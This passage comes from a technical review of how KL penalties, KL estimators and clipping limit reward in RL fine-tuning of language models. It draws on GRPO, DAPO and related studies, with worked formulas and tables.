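| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | above 0.9999 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 | 0.999 |

Under reverse KL, the best policy is right more than half the time only if β is below 1/ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which is 0.46 for the easier problem and 0.072 for the harder one. The best success rate changes abruptly around that point. For the harder problem, lowering β from 0.085 to 0.063 raises it from 11% to 89%.

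Unlike reverse KL, forward KL becomes infinite if the policy stops giving wrong answers altogether, so the best policy still gives them at a rate of about β(1 − *q*) when β is small. But forward KL penalizes the policy very little for making a rare solution common. Raising the success rate on the harder problem from one in a million to one half adds 0.69 nats of forward KL, compared with 6.2 nats of reverse KL.

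Estimating the lost reward from an average success rate can miss most of the loss. Suppose the reference model solves half the problems in a collection 20% of the time and the other half one time in a million. Its average success rate is 10%, and the reverse-KL formula with *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1 predicts near-perfect accuracy. Applying the formula to each half separately gives 99.98% and 2%, for an average of 51%. Nearly all the lost reward comes from problems that the reference model almost never solves, which are often the ones where a developer most wants RL to find something new.

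At β = 0.001, a typical coefficient for reasoning runs, the loss in reachable reward is almost zero, because the factor e<sup>1/β</sup> is about 10<sup>434</sup>, enough to outweigh any prior that matters in practice. So if a penalty this small slows a run, the position of the optimum cannot be the reason.

### How a small penalty could still slow a run

The formula assumes that the policy can move probability from wrong answers to right ones without changing anything else. A real network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training also changes phrasing, length and formatting, and the penalty applies to those changes too. Going from one success in a million to certain success needs only 13.8 nats of reverse KL, a penalty of 0.014 at β = 0.001. But even a coefficient this small can produce a large penalty when chains of reasoning are long. If the policy's style drifts by an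 average of 0.05 nats per token over responses of 10,000 tokens, the total is 500 nats and the penalty is 0.5, half the reward for a right answer.

The penalty also affects each update, however good the eventual optimum is. A GRPO group with no right answer only pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If the policy solves a problem one time in a thousand, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no right answer. Each pull is weak at β = 0.001 and vanishes where the policy still matches the reference model, so it is hard to say without experiments whether their combined effect is large. The penalty for a single token has no upper limit, but at this coefficient it is at most 0.014 even for a token to which the reference model gives a one-in-a-million probability.

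Reward scaling matters as well, since halving the reward for a right answer has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β. GRPO rescales rewards automatically, so its β cannot go straight into the formula. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 1 between a right and a wrong answer into

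$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where *p* is the success rate of the policy that generated the samples. The gap is 2 when half the answers are right and 4.1 when one in 16 is, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 in the first case and like 0.024 in the second. Because *p* changes during training, so does the target. If each round of training reaches its optimum exactly, the success rate follows

$$p_n = \sigma\!\left(\operatorname{logit} q + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

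where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Any value at which this sequence settles is higher than *q*. The analysis leaves out clipping and uses the true success rate, whereas GRPO has to estimate it from a group. At a true rate of one in a million the gap would be about 1,000, but a group of 16 can never show a gap above 4.1, and it will almost always contain no right answer at all.

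GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each response. In the usual loss, this divides the reward term and the penalty by the same length, so the balance between them at each token is unchanged. But long responses count for less, so the updates no longer exactly follow the gradient of the penalised objective.

The way GRPO estimates KL is a further complication. Its usual estimate for a token is *u* − ln *u* − 1, where *u* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this equals the reverse KL. Training, however, differentiates the estimate itself while treating the samples as fixed, and on fresh samples the average of that gradient is

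$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]$$

which is the gradient of the forward KL for that token. The forward-KL columns of the table may therefore be the better rough guide to GRPO, even though its penalty is nominally a reverse KL.

Mroueh's own experiment suggests that a run can stop far short of any of these optima. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. After one pass through the data, the average success rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. Under the unnormalised reverse-KL formula, a question that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts would reach a 96% success rate, and normalisation would raise it further. The test questions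 were new to the model, so poor generalisation explains part of the shortfall, but the penalty's optimum is probably not what limited the average to 37.5%.

### Reward gain per unit of drift

The right-or-wrong formula needs *q*, which has no counterpart when a reward model gives graded scores. A more general limit depends only on how the rewards of the reference model's responses are spread. Since no policy can exceed β log *Z* on the penalised objective, its gain in average reward satisfies

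$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r-\bar r)/\beta}\right]$$

where r̄ is the reference model's average reward. Suppose the rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance *s*². The last term is then at most *s*²/(2β). The inequality holds for every positive β, so one can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, β = *s*/√(2 KL), which gives

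$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Mroueh established this bound in a 2024 paper and stressed that no training algorithm can exceed it. Doubling the largest possible gain requires four times the KL. Fatter tails would allow a larger gain, which is why the heavy-tailed errors studied by Kwa and colleagues can produce large proxy rewards with almost no KL.

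For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound requires no further assumption about the tails and becomes √(KL/2). It can be very loose for solutions that the reference model rarely finds. With 0.1 nats of KL, the bound permits a gain of 0.22, but if the reference model solves a problem one time in a million, the policy can reach a success rate of only about 0.012.

Best-of-*n* sampling from the reference model has its own KL limit:

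$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Earlier papers treated this limit as the exact KL. Mroueh credits Beirami and colleagues with proving in 2024 that it is an upper bound when the set of possible responses is finite and no two have the same reward. Mroueh extended the result to rewards with ties and to infinite sets of responses, provided a random mapping can recover the distribution of responses from their rewards. For *n* = 1,000 the limit is 5.9 nats, and the square-root bound then allows a gain of 3.4 standard deviations if rewards are normally distributed. The best of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-*n* comes close to the largest gain possible at this KL.

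Training runs show a similar pattern. Korbak and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues (2022), who used RL to train assistants on human preferences, found that reward was roughly linear in √KL throughout training. Korbak and colleagues list this among the regularities that their Bayesian account did not yet explain. One possible explanation is that rewards are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is *s*, multiplying the distribution by e<sup>*r*/β</sup> raises the mean by *s*²/β and gives a KL of *s*²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly *s*√(2 KL). This holds for the best policy at each β, but a policy partway through training may not be the best at any β.

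Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the bound with an equality. For the best policy, log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) is *r*/β minus a constant. Averaging it under π\* gives the reverse KL, and averaging its negative under π<sub>ref</sub> gives the forward KL. The constant cancels when the two are added, leaving

$$\text{gain} = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

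In the table's first row, with *q* = 0.1 and reverse KL, the divergences are 0.073 and 0.059 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.132. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their result disproves square-root scaling. Their result rules out the scaling as a general law, but the upper bound still holds, and the scaling is exact for normally distributed rewards.

They also show how to estimate the best possible gain before training, by sampling responses from the reference model and weighting each by e<sup>*r*/β</sup>. This should work best when β is fairly large. With a small β, a few top-scoring samples dominate the estimate, and a solution that occurs once in a million responses will usually be missing from the sample.

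Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared actual methods with this limit on two tasks, making responses safer and summarising Reddit posts. Best-of-*n* came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO earned substantially less reward at the same KL. On these tasks, a better training method could in principle recover a good part of the reward that RL missed, without loosening the constraint.

### Whether sampling is the tighter limit

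Fine-tuning may miss a solution because the policy never samples it, rather than because of the penalty, and removing the penalty may then not help. If the policy solves a problem one time in a million, a run that draws 160 responses to it has about a 0.016% chance of producing a correct answer. At β = 0.001 the penalised optimum would solve the problem almost every time, but without a correct sample, training gets no signal to move towards it. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, a single group of 16 responses contains a correct answer 81% of the time. The penalty would be the tighter limit on that problem at β = 1, because the best policy under reverse KL solves it only 23% of the time.

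Mroueh's GSM8K run offers some evidence for the sampling explanation. On the test questions he tracked, success rates that started at zero barely moved. Mroueh notes that this follows from his recursion, in which a reference probability of exactly zero can never grow. But he estimated each rate from 50 samples, and a question with a true success rate of 1% would show no success about 61% of the time. Even at β = 0.1, the penalty would let the success rate on such a question rise above 99%. Training used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its most likely tokens nearly every time, so unusual solutions were even less likely to appear. The evidence is only suggestive, since he selected a few questions for the plot and the model had not trained on them.

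The wider dispute is about whether RL teaches a model new reasoning or only makes it better at producing what it could already do. Yue and colleagues raised this question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. The paper on plasticity-preserving regularisation cites their work for the claim that RL can suppress useful reasoning already present in the starting model. One sceptical view is that RL mainly sharpens the model's distribution, making likely responses still more likely.

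Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested that version by running the same RL procedure with two different rewards. One was correctness on mathematics problems. The other was the response's probability under the starting model, which gives the policy no information about whether an answer is right. They also tried sharpening without training, using beam search, which looks for high-probability responses, and power sampling, which draws from a more concentrated version of the model's distribution.

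For two 3-billion-parameter models on Math-500 and Minerva-Math, sharpening without training improved on ordinary sampling and sometimes rivalled training on the task reward. On harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, sharpening did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on the task reward still helped. Training on response probability alone was also unstable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% on Math-500 at its best checkpoint and then fell to 19.6%, whereas training it on the task reward reached 66.9% without a similar collapse. The policy trained on probability drifted towards short responses, which tend to have the highest probability.

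These results count against the idea that RL gains are only increased confidence. They do little to rule out the sampling explanation, because a task reward can raise accuracy by promoting right answers that the model already sometimes gives. Mittal and colleagues measured accuracy on a single attempt, which cannot distinguish a newly learned solution from one the starting model found once in fifty attempts. A more direct test would be to look for problems that the starting model fails in many thousands of attempts and the trained policy solves.

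Mittal and colleagues also varied the penalty weight β, and lower values gave better and more stable accuracy on Math-500. This fits the view that the penalty limits reward. But many of those runs penalised distance from a sharpened copy of the starting model, which is itself an unstable target, so part of the improvement may have come from weakening the pull towards that copy.

The two limits can also take effect at different times. Training on easier problems may teach the policy a method that also works on a harder one, so it begins to sample solutions that the starting model almost never gave. The penalty, however, still measures drift from the original reference model. Suppose that model solved the harder problem one time in a million and the policy now solves it 5% of the time. Under a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.1, the training objective is highest at a success rate of about 2%,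 so further training pushes the policy back down. The penalty then replaces sampling as the tighter limit, unless the developer lowers β or replaces the reference model with a more recent copy of the policy.

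## What runs show when the penalty is strengthened, weakened or removed

The formula for the best policy suggests that a penalty should barely reduce reward at β = 0.001 and reduce it a good deal at β = 1. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this range on a model that had begun to over-optimise, which is when a penalty should be most useful.

### A thousandfold range of coefficients

Huang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, peaked at 37% after 140 steps and then fell. They resumed training from that best checkpoint with a KL penalty, setting its weight β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They used the same checkpoint as the reference model, so the penalty discouraged movement away from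 the best policy so far. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall straight away. The three smaller coefficients delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the largest, β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. None of the four values gave a lasting gain, although a value between 0.1 and 1 might have done better than either. Huang and colleagues chose the starting checkpoint by its AIME24 score, so luck probably raised the peak a little, but it cannot explain the continued decline.

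A simplified case shows how a penalty can fail in both ways. Suppose a policy can use either a sound method, which solves 60% of all problems, or a shortcut, which solves 90% of the training problems but only 40% of new ones. The reference model uses the shortcut one time in ten. If the policy can change only how often it uses each method, the best policies under a reverse-KL penalty are:

| | Use of the shortcut | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new problems |
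|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 63% | 58% |
| β = 1 | 13% | 64% | 57% |
| β = 0.1 | 69% | 81% | 46% |
| β = 0.01 or 0.001 | almost 100% | 90% | 40% |

With the two smallest coefficients, the penalised objective is highest when the policy almost always takes the shortcut, so the penalty can only slow the decline. With β = 1, the shortcut stays rare. But the penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, not on whether the move is an improvement, so a method that was equally successful in training and also worked on new problems would likewise have risen from 10% to only 13%.

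### Divergence in both directions

Huang and colleagues measured the divergence between the policy and the reference model in both directions after 100 further training steps. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and remained disproportionately large.

They conclude that the policy had dropped solution methods that the reference model still used, which raises forward KL much more than reverse KL. Even if the policy kept only a method with a 10% share under the reference model, the reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.1 would be 0.23, which a rise of 23 percentage points in training accuracy would offset.

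They attribute the lack of progress at β = 1 to the penalty suppressing useful and harmful changes alike. Long responses make this worse because the penalties for small changes in wording add up. In GRPO, prompts whose responses all earn the same reward only pull the policy back toward the reference model, but they cannot be responsible here because DAPO discards them.

The measurements fit this explanation but do not establish that lost coverage caused the fall in accuracy. Huang and colleagues also found that training stayed stable when they added one correct response from the reference model to every group, which gives the explanation some further support. But this change also gave the policy extra correct examples, so the stability cannot be attributed to coverage alone.

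### Coefficients in published recipes

Developers had already moved to very small penalty coefficients. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, used β = 0.001, according to Huang and colleagues. That is the smallest of the four values they tested and a fiftieth of the 0.05 that Zheng and colleagues had recommended for PPO with a reward model.

Yu and colleagues removed the penalty in *DAPO* (March 2025). According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), they did this to let the policy explore further from its starting point and to save memory. Omitting the reference model saves about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. DAPO also widened the clipping range and changed how training selects prompts and averages the loss, so its results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

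Some recipes from 2026 also leave out the penalty. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) set β to zero when they trained models to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of such tasks. It also improved on tests outside its training tasks, from 46.2% to 55.3% on fixing software bugs and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics with access to a terminal. These gains suggest that training without a penalty doesn't always damage other skills. But both tests reward careful use of a terminal, which the model had practised, so they are weaker evidence about skills such as general conversation.

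Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 steps. They made training more stable by sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 and by computing the model's final layer at higher precision, which reduced the numerical mismatch between the sampling and training software. Fixing faults in the environments where the model ran its commands sometimes allowed smooth training for 1,000 steps instead of a collapse at 300. A KL penalty would not have fixed any of these problems, though it might have limited the damage. Ivison and colleagues also reported each run's best checkpoint on Terminal-Bench Lite, a form of early stopping that partly substitutes for a penalty.

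*Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents, likewise uses PPO with clipping and no KL term. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a library for large-scale RL, also seems to have removed the KL term it used to offer in its loss.

Some training recipes still use the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a recipe for very long training runs, which kept the penalty and periodically replaced the reference model. It also cites MiniMax-01, whose loss limits how much the penalty can affect any one response.

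A successful recipe with β = 0 shows that a model can improve without the penalty. Measuring how much the penalty limits improvement requires running the same recipe with and without it. The result also depends on how the code calculates the penalty, because some common versions do not update the policy in the direction the objective requires.

### Three ways to estimate the KL divergence

Training code usually estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens in one of three ways. With *u* again standing for the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimators are

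$$k_1 = -\ln u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \ln u$$

In a simple example, a single token has two options, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, while the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The true reverse KL is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | Value when the policy samples A | Value when it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*<sub>1</sub> | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
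| *k*<sub>2</sub> | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| *k*<sub>3</sub> | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Both *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>3</sub> have the right average. GRPO uses *k*<sub>3</sub> because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. If the policy gave A a probability of 60%, the standard deviation would be 0.005 for *k*<sub>3</sub> and 0.20 for *k*<sub>1</sub>. The lower variance depends on the two models being close. In the 90% case, the standard deviations are nearly equal, at 0.67 for *k*<sub>3</sub> and 0.66 for *k*<sub>1</sub>. Liu and colleagues point out that the variance of *k*<sub>3</sub> can be infinite.

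PPO recipes traditionally put the KL estimate *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward, where it acts as a fixed number that raises or lowers the sampled response's reward. GRPO puts *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss, so training differentiates the formula directly.

### Why the right average can give the wrong gradient

Changing the policy's parameters alters the average of an estimate in two ways. It changes the estimate's value for each token, and it changes how often the policy samples that token. The gradient of the average therefore has two terms:

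$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$$

The gradient of the expected penalty has two terms, one from how the estimate changes on fixed samples and one from how the policy's distribution of samples changes. Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. An estimator with the right average can therefore give the wrong gradient in either place.

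Suppose the policy in the example with A and B has only one parameter, the difference between the two logits. The table shows how strongly, on average, each version of the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. A negative number means the penalty pushes the policy further away.

| Estimator and place | Average pull | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward | 0.20 | The gradient of reverse KL |
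| *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss | 0 | No penalty, only noise |
| *k*<sub>2</sub> in the loss | 0.20 | The gradient of reverse KL |
| *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss | 0.40 | The gradient of forward KL |
| *k*<sub>3</sub> in the reward | −0.20 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

With *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss, the reference model's probability disappears from the gradient because it does not depend on the policy's parameters. The remaining term averages to zero, but it still adds noise in any finite batch, and a larger β increases that noise.

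The policy already produces B less often than the reference model does, so a proper penalty should make B more likely. But when *k*<sub>3</sub> is in the reward, it subtracts 2.39β whenever the policy samples B and only 0.14β when it samples A, which makes B even rarer. The term does push in the right direction when the policy has made a rare token common, so its error is worst when the policy is narrowing.

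By contrast, *k*<sub>2</sub> has the wrong average but gives the correct gradient for reverse KL. Liu and colleagues proved that *k*<sub>2</sub> in the loss is equivalent to *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward when the policy trains on samples it has just generated. Their proof treats a whole response as a single action. Code that sums *k*<sub>2</sub> token by token corrects each token for its own divergence but not for its effect on later tokens. If an unusual opening leads the policy into an unusual style, *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward can also discourage the opening for the divergence that follows, while the token-by-token version acts on each unusual token separately.

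GRPO's version of the KL penalty pulls on a sampled token in proportion to 1 − *u*, where *u* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Reverse KL requires a pull proportional to −ln *u*. The two nearly agree when *u* is close to 1. If the policy makes a token a hundred times more likely than the reference model does, reverse KL gives a pull of 4.6 against it and GRPO's version only 0.99. If the policy makes it a hundred times less likely, the pulls in its favour are 4.6 and 99. GRPO's penalty therefore only weakly discourages tokens that the policy has made much more likely, but occasionally pushes very hard to restore tokens that it has made much less likely.

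### The missing importance weight

PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by ρ, the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, because the samples may come from a slightly older policy. GRPO does not multiply its KL term by this ratio.

Shah and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 paper on regularized policy gradients (RPG), with the observation that multiplying the KL estimate by ρ gives the correct gradient for each token's reverse KL. The derivative of the product is

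$$\nabla_\theta(\rho k) = \rho\,\big(\nabla_\theta k + k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big)$$

The weight restores the term that GRPO leaves out. For *k*<sub>3</sub>, the two parts contribute 1 − *u* and *u* − 1 − ln *u*, which sum to −ln *u*, as reverse KL requires. The omission matters even on the first update of a batch, because ρ equals 1 at that point but its derivative is not zero.

This correction applies to each token separately. Correcting the divergence of a whole response would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and the product can vary widely. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the product over 1,000 tokens will often be off by a factor of nearly five. Shah and colleagues therefore used experiments to compare the estimators on older samples.

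### Training runs with each estimator

Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 mathematics problems, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reference model was always the initial model. To keep the comparison simple, they used an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. In the main runs, every update used fresh samples.

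The results were largely what the gradients would predict. Putting *k*<sub>3</sub> in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. With *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss, the Llama runs were unstable at every coefficient except 0.1, and the Qwen run was unstable at β = 1. The stable runs with *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss performed much like runs without a penalty. Liu and colleagues also found *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss almost indistinguishable from no penalty when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with β = 0.5. The noise from this term does not always do visible harm, but the term never provides the protection expected of a penalty.

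Training was stable both with *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward and with *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model with *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward did 6% better on mathematics tests and 19% better on college physics, chemistry and biology. These are relative gains, so an increase from 50% to 53% counts as 6%. The Llama model gained 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences.

A further experiment by Shah and colleagues strengthens the case that the gradient explains the gap. They added the estimate to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient, and tested *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>3</sub> this way at β = 0.1. Both versions outperformed *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss alone, so *k*<sub>3</sub> gave better results once its gradient was correct.

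The same coefficient can still constrain the model more in one setup than in another. In the example with A and B, *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss constrains the model twice as strongly as *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward. Smaller coefficients generally gave better results in these runs, so part of the advantage of *k*<sub>1</sub> may come from a looser constraint. Comparing the models at the same measured divergence, or each at its own best coefficient, would separate this effect from any other advantage of *k*<sub>1</sub>.

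Liu and colleagues compared *k*<sub>2</sub> and *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss. The policy trained with *k*<sub>2</sub> stayed closer to the reference model and kept a slightly higher entropy, and its rewards and response lengths fluctuated less. The correct gradient of *k*<sub>2</sub> therefore made the constraint more effective in this experiment, but both penalties lowered the training reward relative to a run without one.

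### What these results mean for the coefficient sweep

The main runs in *ARMOR* used *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss, where its gradient is on average that of forward KL for each token. Reverse KL's weak penalty for lost methods therefore cannot fully explain the results of those runs.

Sampling may explain why *k*<sub>3</sub> still failed to preserve the lost methods. Suppose the reference model chooses a certain first step 30% of the time and the policy now chooses it once in 10,000 responses. Nearly all of the pull towards restoring that step comes from the rare responses that include it. With 16 responses per prompt, as in *ARMOR*, only about one group in 625 contains such a response. The other groups provide almost no pull, even though the average over all groups is correct.

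Huang and colleagues repeated the sweep with *k*<sub>2</sub>, saw the same pattern, and concluded that the dilemma lies in the KL objective itself. The second sweep makes it unlikely that the error of *k*<sub>3</sub> caused the result. But *k*<sub>2</sub> gives the exact gradient only for samples from the current policy, and their recipe used each batch for 16 updates. Their conclusion may be right, but they would still need to test *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward, the version that did best in most of the comparisons by Shah and colleagues.

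Other measurements by Shah and colleagues cast some doubt on whether forward KL predicts performance. Their policy with *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward had a higher forward KL and lower entropy than the one with *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss, but scored better on the tests. The researchers found no explanation. Those runs were shorter and did not reach the stage at which accuracy declines, so lost coverage could still reduce accuracy later.

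### The cost of the constraint itself

The penalty can reduce performance even when it is implemented correctly. Shah and colleagues put *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward, which gives the correct gradient for fresh samples, and found that accuracy still fell as they raised β from 0.05 to 1. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty outperformed every run with β = 0.1. At coefficients of this size, the constraint itself causes a substantial part of the lost performance, and the choice of estimator adds to the loss.

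These coefficients are 50 to 1,000 times larger than the one in DeepSeek-R1. At β = 0.001, every version of the penalty normally has a very small effect on an update, so removing it should change little. However, GRPO's version can occasionally have a large effect. For the first step that the policy has almost abandoned, *u* is 3,000, and the pull is about 3 even after multiplying by 0.001, which exceeds the advantage of 1.73 that a single correct response in a group of four receives. Such spikes are rare, and training code usually caps the total gradient, but they are one way that a normally negligible penalty could disturb a run. The developer could fix this with a different estimator or an importance weight and keep the constraint.

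The penalty can also improve performance when the samples are old. Large training runs often generate responses and update the policy in parallel, which saves time but leaves the policy training on responses from an earlier version of itself. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on arithmetic puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward or *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss. They found the same with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a delay of 10 updates. The instability comes from the gap between the current policy and the older one that generated the responses. A KL penalty narrows that gap only indirectly, by keeping both policies near the same reference model.

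## Limiting each update instead of total drift

When a training recipe omits the KL penalty, clipping is usually the main explicit limit left on policy changes. It can stabilize individual updates, but it also slows increases in the probability of rare tokens, some of which may lead to better solutions.

### How clipping treats rare and common tokens

With a clipping range of 0.2, the training objective gives no incentive to raise the probability of a token in a well-rewarded response beyond 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.01, that limit is 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so clipping doesn't stop its probability from rising to 1. A large gradient step or an update driven by other tokens can still push a probability past the limit.

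If a rare token's probability rises by the most that clipping allows in every batch, it takes 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5. A common token's probability can go from 0.9 to 0.999 in one batch. This multiplies it by only 1.11 but cuts the combined probability of all other tokens from 0.1 to 0.001. Clipping does not respond to that hundredfold drop because it depends only on the sampled token's probability ratio.

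The choice of clipping range involves the same trade-off as the KL penalty, but within a single update. A narrow range prevents sudden changes but limits how quickly promising rare tokens can become more likely. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch if the samples come from the current policy, since every ratio is then 1.

### DAPO's higher upper limit

*DAPO* (2025) reports that in early runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly and some groups of responses became nearly identical, which left GRPO little to learn from them. The DAPO recipe therefore raises the upper clipping limit and keeps the lower one unchanged, a change known as Clip-Higher. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model built for programming and agent tasks, gives an upper limit of 0.28 and a lower limit of 0.2. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 moves the ceiling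 for a token with probability 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.0128, and the token then needs at least 16 batches to reach 0.5 instead of 22.

Clip-Higher raised entropy in the DAPO runs and made the samples more diverse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that it reduced entropy collapse in GRPO without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. DAPO leaves the lower clipping limit unchanged because loosening it could let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

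But more entropy does not necessarily speed up learning. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO mathematics problems, with Clip-Higher as the baseline. They then removed one or both clipping limits for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made the reward rise much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both made training fast and stable.

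DAPO's concern about the lower limit was justified when only that limit was relaxed. But the experiment suggests that learning depends on being able to lower the probability of rare tokens quickly, as well as raise it. The experiment used one small model, so the best balance may differ in other settings.

### When two engines disagree about the same model

Clipping relies on an accurate ratio between new and old probabilities. This is hard to get in large training systems, which generate responses with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with separate training software. Even with identical parameters, the two add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones receive it.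 The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the router as the main source of the mismatch in such models.

In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns. Each step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts. All four GRPO runs learned steadily at first, then collapsed as their gradients exploded. Some of these runs made only one update per batch, so reusing old samples could not fully explain the collapses. The usual fixes did not help.

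*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It compares the standard inference engine vLLM with VeXact, an engine built to match the training software's probabilities exactly. Both runs used a simple algorithm with one update per batch and no clipping. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Since only the engine differed, the mismatch alone was enough to cause the deterioration. The study covers mainly mathematics, so it does not measure how often mismatch causes collapse in long tool-using runs.

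Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the training software gives it 0.01. The token then appears in the samples twice as often as it should, so the ratio used to weight it should be 0.5 at the start of the batch. Many systems recompute the old probability with the training software, which makes the ratio 0.01/0.01, or 1, and leaves the oversampling uncorrected.

Using the probability that the inference engine recorded gives the correct weight of 0.5. Even then, training adjusts the probabilities that the training software computes, and the inference engine's probabilities do not always change in the same direction. In the first ten steps of one run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 17.3% of token probabilities fell when their advantage was positive or rose when it was negative, compared with none when VeXact was used.

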